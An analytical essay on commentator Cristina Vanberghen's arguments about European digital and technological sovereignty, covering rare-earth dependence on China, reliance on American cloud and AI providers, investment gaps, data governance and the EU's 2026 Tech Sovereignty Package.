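# Cristina Vanberghen on European digital and technological sovereignty in AI

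## Who Vanberghen is and what European digital sovereignty means

Cristina Vanberghen is a French and Romanian academic and political commentator who writes about artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and consumer law. Much of her recent work concerns Europe's place between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. European politicians, officials and researchers debate the same problem, which they call digital or technological sovereignty. The term roughly means the ability of a state or the European Union to decide, without outside coercion, who builds and runs the technology it relies on and under what rules. Vanberghen has contributed to that debate through short opinion articles, so readers have to piece together her position from a few thousand words.

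### Career and writings

Most public information about her career comes from the biographies that accompany her work. They are promotional and give few dates, so they are decent evidence of the posts she has held but not of her influence. According to ISAIL, an Indian society for AI and law where she sits on the advisory council, she served as a secretary of state in her native Romania and took part in the country's political and economic transition. She has also been a director at the accounting firms Deloitte and Ernst & Young.

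*Beyond NVIDIA’s Hype*, an article Vanberghen published in Modern Diplomacy in November 2025, includes an author's note on her academic career. She earned her doctorate at Leiden in cyber consumer law, roughly the law that protects people who buy things online. She is a senior expert at the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has ties to the European University Institute in Florence, McGill University in Montreal and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. At Yerevan State University in Armenia, she is setting up a centre for international relations and teaches courses on AI and diplomacy and on AI and non-state actors.

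Both biographies mention India repeatedly. She has lectured on the EU's digital partnership with the country, and ISAIL credits her with an article on the EU and "Aatmanirbhar Bharat", the Indian government's self-reliance programme.

Three of her articles, all from 2025, bear directly on European sovereignty in technology:

- In The Conversation on 27 May, Gold and Vanberghen (2025), in *Canada has a chance to lead on AI policy and data governance*, argued that data and the platforms that carry it have become critical infrastructure, and that Canada, as host of that year's G7 summit, could help to shape the world's rules for AI. E. Richard Gold, her co-author, is a law professor at McGill. Data governance here means the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, share and use data.
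- In China Observers' *Rare Earths*, she argued that by betting on battery-electric cars alone, Europe is making itself dependent on Chinese rare earths, the metals in the magnets of most electric motors.
- In Modern Diplomacy on 14 November, she argued that Europe should stop watching the American and Chinese race in AI and use its strength in rule-making to decide what the technology is for.

Vanberghen writes about EU policy while holding a post at the Commission, which proposes it, and in the November article she defends the Commission. She writes that it listens to industry but "remains very steadfast in its goals", and that rumours it would pause implementation of its AI law are "baseless". Five days later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, including the AI law, so her claim about the rumours is worth checking against what followed.

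The articles still state her personal views. The two she wrote alone lack the usual disclaimer that the opinions are the author's own, but she writes both in the first person, and in Modern Diplomacy she describes her reactions to a London summit "as an academic". She also sometimes disagrees with Brussels, which a spokesperson would be unlikely to do in print. In China Observers she calls the scope of the EU's law on critical raw materials insufficient, and she objects to the plan to phase out combustion-engine cars by 2035, which the Commission itself had proposed.

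### Digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy

Neither of those articles contains the phrase "digital sovereignty". Vanberghen writes of "strategic sovereignty" and "strategic autonomy" in the article on rare earths and of "self-reliance" in the one on AI, but she defines none of these terms. Other people in the debate offer definitions, but they don't agree.

Strategic autonomy, the broader idea, is the EU's capacity to act on its own in important matters and to choose its partners freely. The phrase began in defence policy and later spread to trade, energy and technology. Digital sovereignty is usually understood as the part of strategic autonomy that concerns technology. At the European Council meeting of 23 October 2025, heads of government called digital sovereignty a cornerstone of the Union's strategic autonomy, according to Re-Imagine Europa's *European Digital Strategy to advance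 digital sovereignty in the AI era* (2026).

Digital sovereignty differs from self-sufficiency, which hardly anyone in the debate asks for. EUISS, the EU's institute for foreign and security policy research, warned against confusing autonomy with autarky when it commented on the international digital strategy that the Commission published in June 2025. Foreign partners provide resources that Europe lacks, and having more partners reduces its dependence on the United States. Bômont and von der Brelie (2026) also argue in *Autonomy through partnerships* that digital autonomy depends on trusted partners as well as on what Europe can do at home. Vanberghen's wish for closer work with Britain on AI fits this view.

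European law has no binding definition of digital sovereignty, as the geopolitics analyst Sebastian Contin Trillo-Figueroa notes in *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026), an article for the Swiss business school IMD. He concludes that the term is more often a political slogan than a measurable objective. The European Parliament's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025) does not provide a binding definition either, because it is a motion for an own-initiative resolution, which creates no legal duties. The motion had to be based on treaty articles about industry and research.

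Because the term is vague, a minister can announce a data centre, a ban on a Chinese supplier or a new reporting duty for American platforms and call any of them a gain in sovereignty, and there is no agreed test for disputing the claim. Jamal Shahin opened a May 2026 session on the subject for European internet-policy people by describing sovereignty as a concept that means different things to different people, according to Digital Watch's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026). *Is AI made in Europe automatically responsible AI?* (2026), from the Dutch institute TNO, describes it as states, organisations and other groups exercising control over digital resources, which is sensible but leaves open what counts as control.

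### Law, capacity and the freedom to switch

In practice people seem to mean one of three things by control.

Lawyers and privacy advocates tend to take digital sovereignty to mean that only European law should govern European data and systems. Their usual worry is the US CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities compel US companies to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. If a French hospital keeps its patient records in an American cloud company's Frankfurt data centre, EU privacy law applies to those records, but an American court can still order the parent company to hand them over. The company may then face conflicting legal obligations. Moving the servers to Europe doesn't solve this, because the order applies to the company wherever it stores the data. Bria (2024) warns in *European Digital Independence* that the Act could force access to data without the consent of any European authority.

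Sovereignty can also mean ownership of capacity, a more expensive idea under which Europe is sovereign only in what its own companies and public bodies can build. Francesca Bria also holds this view, as do the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the economist Cristina Caffarra. The think tank ECDPM interprets their appeals, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, as calls for a "full-stack" European technology sector, one that runs from data centres through layers of software to the applications people use.

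The remaining sense is the freedom to switch supplier, for which the owner's nationality matters much less. A customer who can leave quickly and at a bearable price is hard to threaten. Simpson's *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy* quotes a study for the European Parliament which concluded that reliance on non-European providers for basic digital infrastructure leaves the EU open to "geopolitically driven coercion". That conclusion holds only to the extent that the EU can't switch to other providers. People who think of sovereignty this way therefore ask for open standards, interoperable systems and several suppliers at each layer, and they accept that some of those suppliers will be foreign.

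It is easy to have one of these without the others. A ministry that can move its files between three American clouds is free to switch, but it owns none of the infrastructure and all its suppliers are subject to the CLOUD Act. If it moves to a single European provider with closed file formats, it improves its position on law and ownership but loses the freedom to switch. The Dutch company ASML is an example of ownership without control. It makes the world's most advanced machines for printing chips, but the Dutch government has barred it from exporting the best of them to China. Contin Trillo-Figueroa, writing for IMD, sees the ban as a sign that Europe doesn't set the geopolitical thresholds it works under.

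His own working definition tries to combine all three senses. He proposes that digital sovereignty is the capacity to choose freely among diverse suppliers, to develop digital capabilities quickly, and to regulate risks based on evidence rather than by excluding suppliers for their nationality. He adds that customers must be able to change provider without excessive cost. This is the most usable definition in the recent debate, but it includes a policy preference that fits poorly with some of his other points. He wants the same security standards for every supplier regardless of origin, and he also wants European law to govern data generated in Europe. But origin matters to the second aim, because whether the CLOUD Act applies to a supplier depends on its ties to the United States.

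His treatment of telecoms equipment has a similar difficulty. He objects that EU restrictions on Huawei and ZTE remove foreign suppliers without creating European ones, and that turning to Ericsson and Nokia only changes which countries the EU is exposed to, since both companies have their headquarters in NATO countries that share intelligence with Washington. But Ericsson is Swedish and Nokia is Finnish, so anyone who defines sovereignty as ownership of capacity would count the switch as a success. Only someone who cares mainly about the number of available suppliers would count it as a loss. Much of the disagreement over such measures depends on which of the three senses of sovereignty a person has in mind.

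Politicians often combine several aims. On 12 May 2026 Teresa Ribera, an executive vice-president of the Commission, called for building European infrastructure, buying European products and enforcing the EU's digital and competition rules, as reported in Agence Europe's *Teresa Ribera says EU must build its own European public digital infrastructure*. Vanberghen's emphasis depends on the subject. On rare earths she wants alternatives to Chinese supply and refineries in Europe, so she emphasises switching suppliers and building capacity. On AI she emphasises law. She wants European law to shape what companies and governments do elsewhere, which is more ambitious than the defensive aim in the CLOUD Act debate of keeping foreign law out of European data.

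### The AI Act's risk tiers

The law she has in mind is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to the risk that a system poses. It bans uses that lawmakers considered unacceptable, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies may sell high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, only if they meet heavy obligations, among which Vanberghen, in Modern Diplomacy, picks out human oversight, data governance and transparency. Chatbots and generators of synthetic images carry a lighter duty, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new obligations. Vanberghen groups these last two categories together as "low-risk AI". Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have a separate set of duties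 because nobody can tell in advance what customers will use such a model for. The Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, so it lets the EU regulate American and Chinese systems, but it does not provide Europe with systems of its own.

### Her argument in steps

Vanberghen never sets her case out formally. Put together, the three articles support a reconstruction along these lines:

1. Europe relies on foreign suppliers for things it cannot quickly replace, and foreign governments can use that reliance as leverage.
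2. European leaders know this and mostly talk about it. Her figure for the habit is Mr Micawber, the debtor in Dickens's *David Copperfield* who is forever waiting for something to turn up.
3. Delay costs more in AI than elsewhere, because the United States and China compete on speed and investment, and because data has become infrastructure that somebody is going to govern.
4. Europe already has a source of power in its rules, which other governments copy, and it gives itself too little credit for them.
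5. Europe should therefore act now, and lead in AI by setting its purpose and its limits. It need not win the race on speed.

The steps are unevenly supported. Her evidence for the first step comes from magnets and car factories. In Modern Diplomacy she gives figures for American and Chinese spending on AI but none for Europe's reliance on foreign chips, cloud services or models, so extending the argument from rare earths to AI requires evidence from other people. The second step is also in some tension with the last, because she criticizes Europe for slowness and then wants it to lead "not through speed but through stewardship". Her answer is what she calls synchronization, which means coordinating the pace of innovation with safety and purpose. The only concrete instrument she offers for this is an international treaty that would let countries apply their own rules within a shared framework.

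Other writers on sovereignty would dispute her move from the fourth step to the fifth. Contin Trillo-Figueroa accepts that regulation can shape markets and hold suppliers to account, but denies that it can build cloud infrastructure or semiconductor capacity. If he is right, then even if every country copied the AI Act, a European ministry would still be renting its computing from a company that a foreign government can order to cut it off.

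## Dependence on foreign suppliers as a source of leverage

Vanberghen's fullest account of how buying from one foreign supplier leads to political exposure is in her China Observers article on rare earths and car parts. Her articles on AI give much less detail. So it makes sense to test the argument on rare earths first, and then see how much of it applies to cloud services and AI models.

### How rare earths became leverage

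Vanberghen writes that China controls more than 80% of the world's rare-earth supply chain. She attributes this more to its lead in processing and refining than to its mineral reserves. Rare-earth elements occur mixed together in ore and are chemically very similar, so separating them takes many steps, and few companies outside China can do it at scale. A new mine in Sweden or Greenland would not help Europe much if the ore still had to go to China for refining.

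Vanberghen argues that European policy makes the exposure worse. The planned phase-out of combustion engines by 2035 pushes carmakers towards battery-electric cars, whose motors use rare earths for which she sees no immediate large-scale substitute. In her account, this commits Europe to a single technology that depends on China, whose government can restrict supply to win concessions. She compares the role of rare earths in Chinese power to that of the dollar in American power.

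Events in 2025 support much of this. The EU gets 98% of its rare-earth magnets from Chinese suppliers, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), and when China tightened export licensing that year, magnet exports fell by three-quarters and several European carmakers had to halt production. Such disruption can also hurt companies that don't buy magnets themselves. The European Central Bank estimates that over 80% of large European firms are within three supply-chain links of a rare-earth producer in China.

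Vanberghen wrongly dates the magnet controls to 2024. In *China’s multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk*, a commentary for the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, Arcesati and Gunter write that Beijing introduced the controls in April in retaliation for Donald Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs, which he announced in April 2025. The error doesn't affect her reasoning, since she has the cause right.

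Arcesati and Gunter also explain how the leverage works, which Vanberghen leaves vague. Because exporters need licences, Beijing can decide company by company who gets supplies. After production lines shut down in June 2025, companies told MERICS that access had improved, but Beijing seemed to be approving enough for current manufacturing and too little to build up stocks, which keeps factories running but leaves their owners vulnerable. Beijing can also loosen licensing for a while so that cheap Chinese exports undercut anyone who has invested in a rival refinery.

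A supplier can do Europe a good deal of harm, even stopping factories, without winning a political concession. Before the EU-China summit of July 2025, Beijing tried to use the controls to make the EU drop its tariffs on subsidised Chinese electric cars, and the EU refused. Washington, by contrast, loosened its restrictions on some of Nvidia's AI chips. The EU's refusal suggests that dependence does not lead to leverage as directly as Vanberghen implies.

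Refused demands may be a poor measure of this leverage, though. EUISS (2026) considers deterrence perhaps the most important effect of China's export controls. In early 2026 Beijing halted all exports of certain critical raw materials to Japan to punish its prime minister for saying that Japanese forces could intervene in a conflict with China. A European government that keeps quiet for fear of similar treatment makes a concession that goes unrecorded. The controls could also widen. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s critical raw materials predicament* describes a second package, from October 2025, which added five more rare earths along with refining and magnet-making equipment, and banned exports for defence use. Beijing suspended it until November 2026.

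Vanberghen's claim that refining is the bottleneck needs some adjusting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists refining among the areas where Europe's supply is potentially secure, and finds the severe weaknesses in mined rare earths and in magnets. The qualifier "potentially" is important. Solvay's plant at La Rochelle in France can separate all seventeen rare earths and expanded its production in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Europe’s rare earth strategy is betting on allies*, but its annual output of roughly 4,000 tonnes is only about 1.5% of China's. Vanberghen's statement that China has "monopolized" the chemical processing is therefore nearly right about volume, but wrong about know-how, which Solvay also has.

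### A portfolio instead of a single path

She proposes five remedies:

- Combustion engines that run on e-fuels, which producers make from captured carbon dioxide and green hydrogen. These cars need far fewer rare earths, though she admits that the fuel is expensive and takes a lot of energy to make.
- Hydrogen fuel-cell vehicles, especially for heavy transport.
- Electric motors without magnets, such as the induction motors in some Teslas. They can be slightly less efficient or more costly.
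- Recycling of old vehicles and electronics, which is still technically difficult and barely profitable.
- Mining and, above all, refining in Europe and its neighbourhood.

None of these would be enough alone, so she wants Europe to pursue them together. A shortage of one material would then affect only part of the transport system.

The principle is sound, but her proposals vary in quality. The magnet-free motor is probably the most practical, but it weakens her case against relying on battery cars. If carmakers can build good electric cars without rare earths, much of Europe's dependence comes from the choice of motor, and Europe could keep the 2035 date. Hydrogen looks weaker than she suggests, because fuel-cell cars also use electric motors, usually with magnets.

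European refineries also have to compete with Chinese prices. EU law sets 2030 targets of extracting 10% of the raw materials the Union consumes, processing 40% and recycling 25%, but the Atlantic Council reports that the EU is not on course to meet any of them. Vanberghen calls for public investment and regulatory clarity, which might get a refinery built but wouldn't protect it if Chinese prices fell. Arcesati and Gunter suggest that governments could act as buyers of last resort at set prices, as the US government has done for Mountain Pass, the country's only rare-earth producer.

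Japan is the best evidence that diversifying suppliers can work. DIIS's *The European Union can go green and lower dependencies on China* recounts that Japan financed the Australian company Lynas to develop a mine in Western Australia and a processing plant in Malaysia, and that by its own ministry's estimate it had cut its rare-earth dependence on China from 90% to 59% by 2020. Japan's remaining dependence still gave Beijing considerable leverage, and in 2026 Beijing cut it off from certain materials.

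### From magnets to cloud services and AI models

In Modern Diplomacy, Vanberghen describes a world splitting into two AI ecosystems, one under Washington and its allies and the other under Beijing, each racing to become self-reliant. She doesn't say what either government could demand of Europe, and none of her three articles names an American cloud provider, so applying her rare-earths argument to the cloud is an inference.

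Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, puts the combined share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at about 70% of the European cloud market. European companies held nearly 30% in 2017 and hold about half that now. Confrontations Europe's *Artificial Intelligence is Leading Us Toward New Bipolar Geopolitics* (2025) puts the three American firms' share at 69%. Meyers counts at least €10.8 billion in agreements between EU governments alone and the large American cloud companies.

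Cloud customers can also become dependent on a single supplier, although no law requires it. A customer that builds its applications on one provider's databases and tools has to rewrite many of them to leave. Nor can it stockpile a cloud service the way a carmaker can stockpile magnets if Beijing lets it buy enough. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* mentions recent statements suggesting that services would keep running for at least six months after someone triggered a "kill switch", which would allow time for diplomacy. But such statements don't guarantee continued service, and six months is a short time to move a ministry's systems.

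The argument about leverage applies less well to AI models. The most advanced ones come from a few mostly American companies, but CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds the rest of the technology stack more fragmented and suggests that competition could turn AI into a commodity. Replacing a model is often easier than leaving a cloud provider, since many applications only send it text and get text back. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, so a company with a copy can keep running it whatever the developer's government later decides. European carmakers have no comparable fallback for magnets. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems, according to Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight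 AI models* (2026).

In CHOICE's *China-US Algorithmic Cold War and Europe’s Strategic Dilemma*, the Indonesian analyst Ronny Sasmita warns that Europeans who fall back on Chinese models and cloud services may tie themselves to Chinese standards and supply chains, and that cutting those ties could deepen dependence on the United States. The Egmont Institute in Brussels finds that recent European policy on electric cars and magnets has largely redistributed dependence.

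Washington has already used its position against individuals. After the Trump administration sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, judges lost access to electronic payments and other services, Meyers notes. Von Thun's *Europe is starting to break up with US big tech* opens with the case of one sanctioned judge, Beti Hohler, a Slovenian living in the Netherlands. Sanctioning a few judges is far less drastic than shutting down a country's cloud, but Pollet (2026), in *How Trump Supercharged the EU’s Tech Independence Push*, credits the sanctions, together with Trump's threats towards Greenland, with persuading Europe's free-market holdouts that reliance on American technology is a vulnerability.

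### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

A larger test came soon afterwards. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Meyers describes the order as a ban on foreigners' access to the Fable and Mythos models, issued for fear that someone would use them for cyberattacks.

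Within a week of the block, Teresa Ribera was citing it as a reason for technological sovereignty, MLex (2026) reported. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires".

The episode shows that one department in Washington could cut European customers off from some of the most capable models on the market, and no European authority had a say. Moving to another American company would have given those customers limited protection, since OpenAI, according to Lawfare, initially restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

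As Meyers describes the episode, Washington was worried about security and made no demand of Europe. The block lasted only nineteen days and covered two models, so customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on its competitors. Those alternatives would be good enough for summarising documents, but in cyber defence, a defender without the best model may miss flaws that an attacker with access to it can find. On 7 July the Commission proposed a plan for AI in cybersecurity, which Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) discussed in the context of that dependence.

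June 2026 is therefore better evidence of vulnerability than of leverage, but the vulnerability may become leverage. Lawfare's analysis describes the new American arrangements as a licensing system in practice, and Beijing uses licensing to choose which European companies get magnets. A later US administration that wanted a concession from the EU would only have to attach conditions to the licenses.

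### Weaker tools and "sovereign" clouds

The main objection to acting on this is that Europe might replace good tools with worse or more expensive ones. CEPA's *Decoupling from the US Cloud* describes European cloud companies as minnows that offer much less than their American competitors. Encompass' *Europe’s tech sovereignty package is about reducing risk not building strength* argues that Europe's growth already lags, largely because its companies adopt new technology slowly, and that pushing them onto inferior products could make this worse. A poorer EU would also be a weaker power. Meyers accepts that extra demand might help European suppliers catch up, but considers this a bet that their customers would pay for in the meantime.

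Vanberghen doesn't answer the objection for digital services in these articles. For cars, she thinks magnet-free motors are worth having even if they cost more. For cloud services, the trade-off probably depends on the customer. A town hall that needs e-mail and file storage gives up little by choosing a European provider, but a company that trains AI models could give up a lot.

American companies say that customers needn't choose. According to Meyers, they promise in their "sovereign cloud" offers to keep data in Europe and encrypt it so that the provider can't read it, and they sometimes run the service through a joint venture under EU control. Abeltino (2026), Google Cloud's head of government affairs for the region, calls Europe's wish to expand its own digital capacity understandable and promotes "open digital sovereignty" in the statement *Choice, compliance, and collaboration*.

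Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) replies that such offers fail on Europeans' two biggest worries, data confidentiality and continuity of service. The legal problem for confidentiality is that the CLOUD Act reaches data held in European data centres. Confrontations Europe points out that this directly contradicts Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which a foreign order to hand over personal data generally must be based on an international agreement.

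The reply's success depends on the offer. Encryption protects data better than storing it in Europe does, if only the customer holds the keys, because the company can then hand over only encrypted files. But most software has to decrypt data to work on it, so encryption protects an archive better than it protects an AI service. A joint venture that Europeans really control might put the data beyond an American court's reach, but it would still need software updates from the United States, which the US government could block as it blocked Anthropic's models. The EU has no agreed test for telling better offers from worse ones. According to EUISS (2025), ENISA's work on a common security certificate for cloud services began as a technical exercise but became a political dispute over American providers that still divided member states in late 2025.

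If her portfolio principle applies to the cloud, which is again an inference, it suggests that Europe need not replace all its foreign providers. A ministry could keep its most sensitive records with a European provider and leave routine work with an American one, in formats that can be moved elsewhere. Contin Trillo-Figueroa makes a similar case at IMD for a choice of suppliers, as he expects Europe to keep needing American and Chinese AI and cloud services. Even the European services would rely on some foreign technology. Meyers reports that when the Commission recently sought sovereign cloud services for its own use, it found no European company that could do without hardware under non-European control.

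## Investment, speed and data: what Europe would have to build

A ministry can move its records to a European provider only if one exists that meets its needs. Vanberghen says little about what building such a provider would cost or who would pay. In Modern Diplomacy, she treats Europe's lag in AI mainly as a problem of pace, which she explains with a metaphor about clocks.

### Three clocks

In Vanberghen's account, China moves fast and emphasizes pragmatism and scale. It coordinates well but leaves some ethical and safety questions open. In the United States, the market sets the pace through competition and innovation, which brings rapid breakthroughs but also volatility. Europe moves slowly and emphasizes safety and precaution, which protects rights but may leave it behind. She thinks this climate will bring more advanced, and possibly riskier, systems into use sooner.

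The metaphor attributes Europe's slowness to caution, which may not be the main cause. OMFIF's *Europe's AI moment* points out that China regulates AI heavily and still advances. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, puts more blame on Europe's fragmented market, its shortage of investors willing to take risks and its dependence on foreign cloud companies, but concedes that a reputation for strict rules also deters founders and investors. If that's right, Europe could loosen its rules and still be slow. China's pace may also be less reliable than it looks. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, lists cash-strapped local governments and slumping private investment among the reasons to doubt AI Plus, Beijing's policy for spreading AI through the economy.

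Vanberghen proposes synchronizing innovation, safety and purpose. She writes that slowing the fast clocks or speeding up the slow one would not be enough. She does not name a budget for this or an institution to run it.

Europe would have to build and adopt AI faster, which would take money, electricity and data centres. It would also have to persuade Washington and Beijing to accept some common checks, presumably through the treaty Vanberghen favours. Neither government has an obvious reason to agree while it thinks it is in a race, and Europe has few leading AI developers whose restraint it could offer in exchange.

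### The American and Chinese figures

To show how fast the United States and China are moving, Vanberghen writes that Washington's AI Action Plan "marshals" more than $320 billion of private investment, and that China's AI Plus is spending $98 billion in 2025, up 48%. She cites no source for either figure, and both appear to predate the policies she links them to.

The $320 billion matches a forecast from February 2025. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta expected their combined capital spending to exceed that sum during the year, up from $246 billion in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). The Trump administration didn't publish its plan until July, so the plan did not raise this money. It may encourage such investment, since Just Security describes it as supporting initiatives led by the private sector. Stargate, Vanberghen's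 example, is a separate venture by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle and isn't included in the four companies' total.

The $98 billion is the top of a range that Bank of America forecast in June 2025. It expected China's capital spending on AI to reach between $84 billion and $98 billion that year, with up to $56 billion coming from government and about $24 billion from internet companies (Tech Wire Asia, 2025). The forecast can't be the budget for the AI Plus programme, because China's State Council issued the programme only in August, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*.

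Growth of 48% to $98 billion implies that China spent about $66 billion in 2024. The bottom of the forecast range would then mean growth of only 27%, less than the 30% increase the four American companies were planning. Whether China was increasing its spending faster therefore depends on which end of the forecast is right. In either case, the gap in dollars widened, from about $180 billion in 2024 to at least $222 billion in 2025.

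Even that comparison is rough, because the two totals count different kinds of money. They cover roughly the same year, although Vanberghen dates only the Chinese one. The American figure includes everything the four companies build or buy worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out all other companies and the government. The Chinese figure covers only AI and includes public money. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Chinascope quotes, private investment in AI in the United States was 12 times China's in 2024, whereas the capital spending figures for that year give a ratio of less than four to one.

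The American total was higher than forecast. The four companies spent $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), or about $410 billion, according to Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026). Some of the money went on things other than AI. IDC (2026) puts worldwide spending on AI infrastructure at $318 billion for that year, so a good part of the four companies' spending must have gone on things that IDC doesn't count.

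As of February, the same companies planned to spend around $650 billion in 2026, and by the end of April Fortune reported that the total could pass $700 billion. Chinese companies' spending is growing quickly from a lower base. Tencent's capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 was 176% higher than a year earlier, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, but the rating agency Moody's still expects the gap between American and Chinese computing capacity to widen. At the end of 2025, American data centres had a capacity of 52 gigawatts and Chinese ones 28.

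### What Europe has spent and what it has announced

Vanberghen gives no European figure to compare with these. Csernatoni cites Draghi's figures for venture capital actually invested in AI in 2023: $8 billion in the EU, $15 billion in China and $68 billion in the United States. Venture funding can fall quickly, and not only in Europe. The Carnegie Endowment reports that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, a year in which Bank of America expected Chinese capital spending on AI to surge.

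The larger European sums are mostly announcements. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors pledged about €150 billion of that over five years, and €20 billion was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most advanced models. Spread evenly over five years, €200 billion would be €40 billion a year, less than half of what Amazon planned to spend in 2025.

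The AI factories are further along than the gigafactories. They are smaller centres, built around public supercomputers, where start-ups and researchers can get computing time, and the EU had selected 19 of them by October 2025. In June 2026, sixteen months after von der Leyen's speech, the formal call for gigafactory bids had still not opened. The British trade body techUK expected it "this summer", according to its analysis on Wired-Gov, *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026).

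How much Europe would need to spend depends on its goal. Csernatoni cites a Bertelsmann Stiftung report that puts the cost of complete digital independence at €300 billion over a decade, less than half of what four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. That estimate seems likely to be too low if independence includes leading AI models, since Europe would have to keep up with competitors who raise their budgets every year. It may be more realistic if the aim is dependable cloud services for governments and hospitals.

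Europe might also gain more from using AI well than from building the largest models. OMFIF argues that it could do this in industries where it is already strong, such as manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and logistics. But Europe is also behind in using AI. Vanberghen writes that more than 60% of large enterprises in China use it, while Csernatoni gives 11% for EU firms. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap, because the Chinese one covers only large firms, which adopt new technology earlier than small ones. Still, 11% is far below the EU's target of 75% by 2030.

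### Data as infrastructure

AI systems need more than computing power. Gold and Vanberghen also count data as infrastructure, and argue that its quality matters more than the sophistication of the algorithm. They give examples of fields that AI is changing, from health care to climate science.

In those fields the claim is quite convincing. A model that predicts whether a molecule will bind to a protein learns from laboratory measurements. If laboratories measure in incompatible ways, or publish only the experiments that worked, a better algorithm can't recover what is missing. The claim is less convincing for general-purpose models. In January 2025, American share prices fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek rivalled OpenAI's and Google's models at a fraction of the cost, without Nvidia's most advanced chips. Better training methods accounted for much of that achievement.

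Gold and Vanberghen propose common standards for open datasets, trusted hubs through which institutions can share data, and legal and diplomatic coordination between countries. They addressed these proposals to Canada and the other G7 members ahead of the June 2025 summit at Kananaskis. Their article is about international cooperation, not European sovereignty.

The summit delivered little of this. The leaders agreed on a "roadmap" for AI adoption, with help for small companies and better access to computing power, but on no major new rules, according to The Logic's *Canada wants to be the world's government AI lab*. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the leaders barely discussed how to govern leading AI models. If seven fairly like-minded governments would not take up the subject, a treaty that includes China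 seems unlikely soon.

Open data across borders would help make Europe more sovereign in some ways. Common formats make it easier to change supplier, and a European start-up that can't afford to collect its own data could use what others share. But a dataset open to Europeans is usually open to everyone, and the companies with the most computing power can do the most with it. Europe could end up supplying well-organised data for American models and then paying to use them.

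How openly Europe should share data probably depends on the kind of data. Europe loses little by publishing temperature records or satellite images, and climate science needs them from everywhere. Patient records are private, valuable and hard to replace. A trusted hub could let researchers analyse these records without taking copies, so Europe could share them and still keep control. This works only if the hub is under European control. Running it on an American company's cloud would again expose the records to the CLOUD Act, so the proposal for data depends on computing infrastructure that Europe lacks.

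### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The Commission presented the Tech Sovereignty Package, its most ambitious attempt to supply that infrastructure, in June 2026, seven months after Vanberghen's article on the clocks. The package consists of two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and a revised Chips Act, and two strategy papers, one on open-source software and one on digital technology in energy. All three of her articles predate it, but it is the sort of action she was asking for when she compared Europe to Mr Micawber.

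The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) would fund research, speed up the building of data centres and change how governments buy cloud services. It sets a goal of tripling the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Developers would get faster permits, especially in designated "acceleration zones". Tripling capacity would take about €200 billion of mostly private investment, according to *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Although this figure equals InvestAI's total, it is an estimate of what data centres would need, and nobody has pledged it.

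For government purchases, CADA would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance, which RUSI summarises like this:

- Level 1 requires the provider to keep data within the EU.
- Level 2 adds audits and measures to limit foreign control.
- Level 3 rules out foreign control and sets requirements for EU staff.
- Level 4 requires full European development and control.

Each member state would assess how sensitive its public services are and decide which level each one needs. If an audit found a provider in breach, the customer would have to switch to a provider that complied.

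Electron Libre's *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions* criticizes the proposal for using "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times without defining either. The levels matter more than a definition would, since they would give buyers a common test for "sovereign cloud" offers, which the EU has so far failed to agree on. Level 1 alone would do little about the CLOUD Act, so real protection against foreign orders starts at higher levels.

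The levels also matter for the closer partnership with Britain that Vanberghen wants. At the London summit she teased Mati Staniszewski, the Polish co-founder of the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, for not staying in Europe. He answered that he was in the UK, and she concluded that it may be time to strengthen ties with "our power wing on the other side of the Channel", though she doesn't say how. Under CADA the Commission could designate countries outside the EU whose providers would be eligible up to level 3, and techUK wants the British government to make designation a priority. British companies could then compete for much sensitive work, though not the most sensitive. Without designation, CADA could create new barriers between the EU and Britain.

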